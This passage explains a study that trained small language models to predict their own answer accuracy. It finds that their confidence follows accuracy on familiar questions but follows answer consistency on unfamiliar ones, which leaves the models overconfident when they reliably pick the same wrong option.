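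Researchers can also train a model to produce a confidence. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained a modified copy of each model to predict, before answering a question, the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. They then tested the copy on topics left out of the training.

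The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Some of this gain may come from the change of method, because the models stated percentages in words before training, while afterward an added component computed confidence from their internal activity. A high correlation also doesn't establish calibration, since adding 0.2 to every confidence would leave the correlation unchanged.

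When test questions resembled the training questions, the models' stated confidence followed their accuracy. On less familiar questions, it followed their consistency, which measures how far a model concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. If a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

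On an arithmetic test very similar to its training, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On a medical test covering specialties that weren't in its training questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was far too confident on medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine.

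Measuring confidence by agreement among samples has the same weakness, because a model that strongly favors a wrong answer will give it nearly every time. This is a form of grouping loss, so lowering the confidence of all high-agreement answers can calibrate them but won't help anyone find the wrong ones.

The models were small and answered without written reasoning, so larger models may learn something different. But for any model trained this way, a test on familiar kinds of question could make its confidence look more reliable than it will be on unfamiliar ones.
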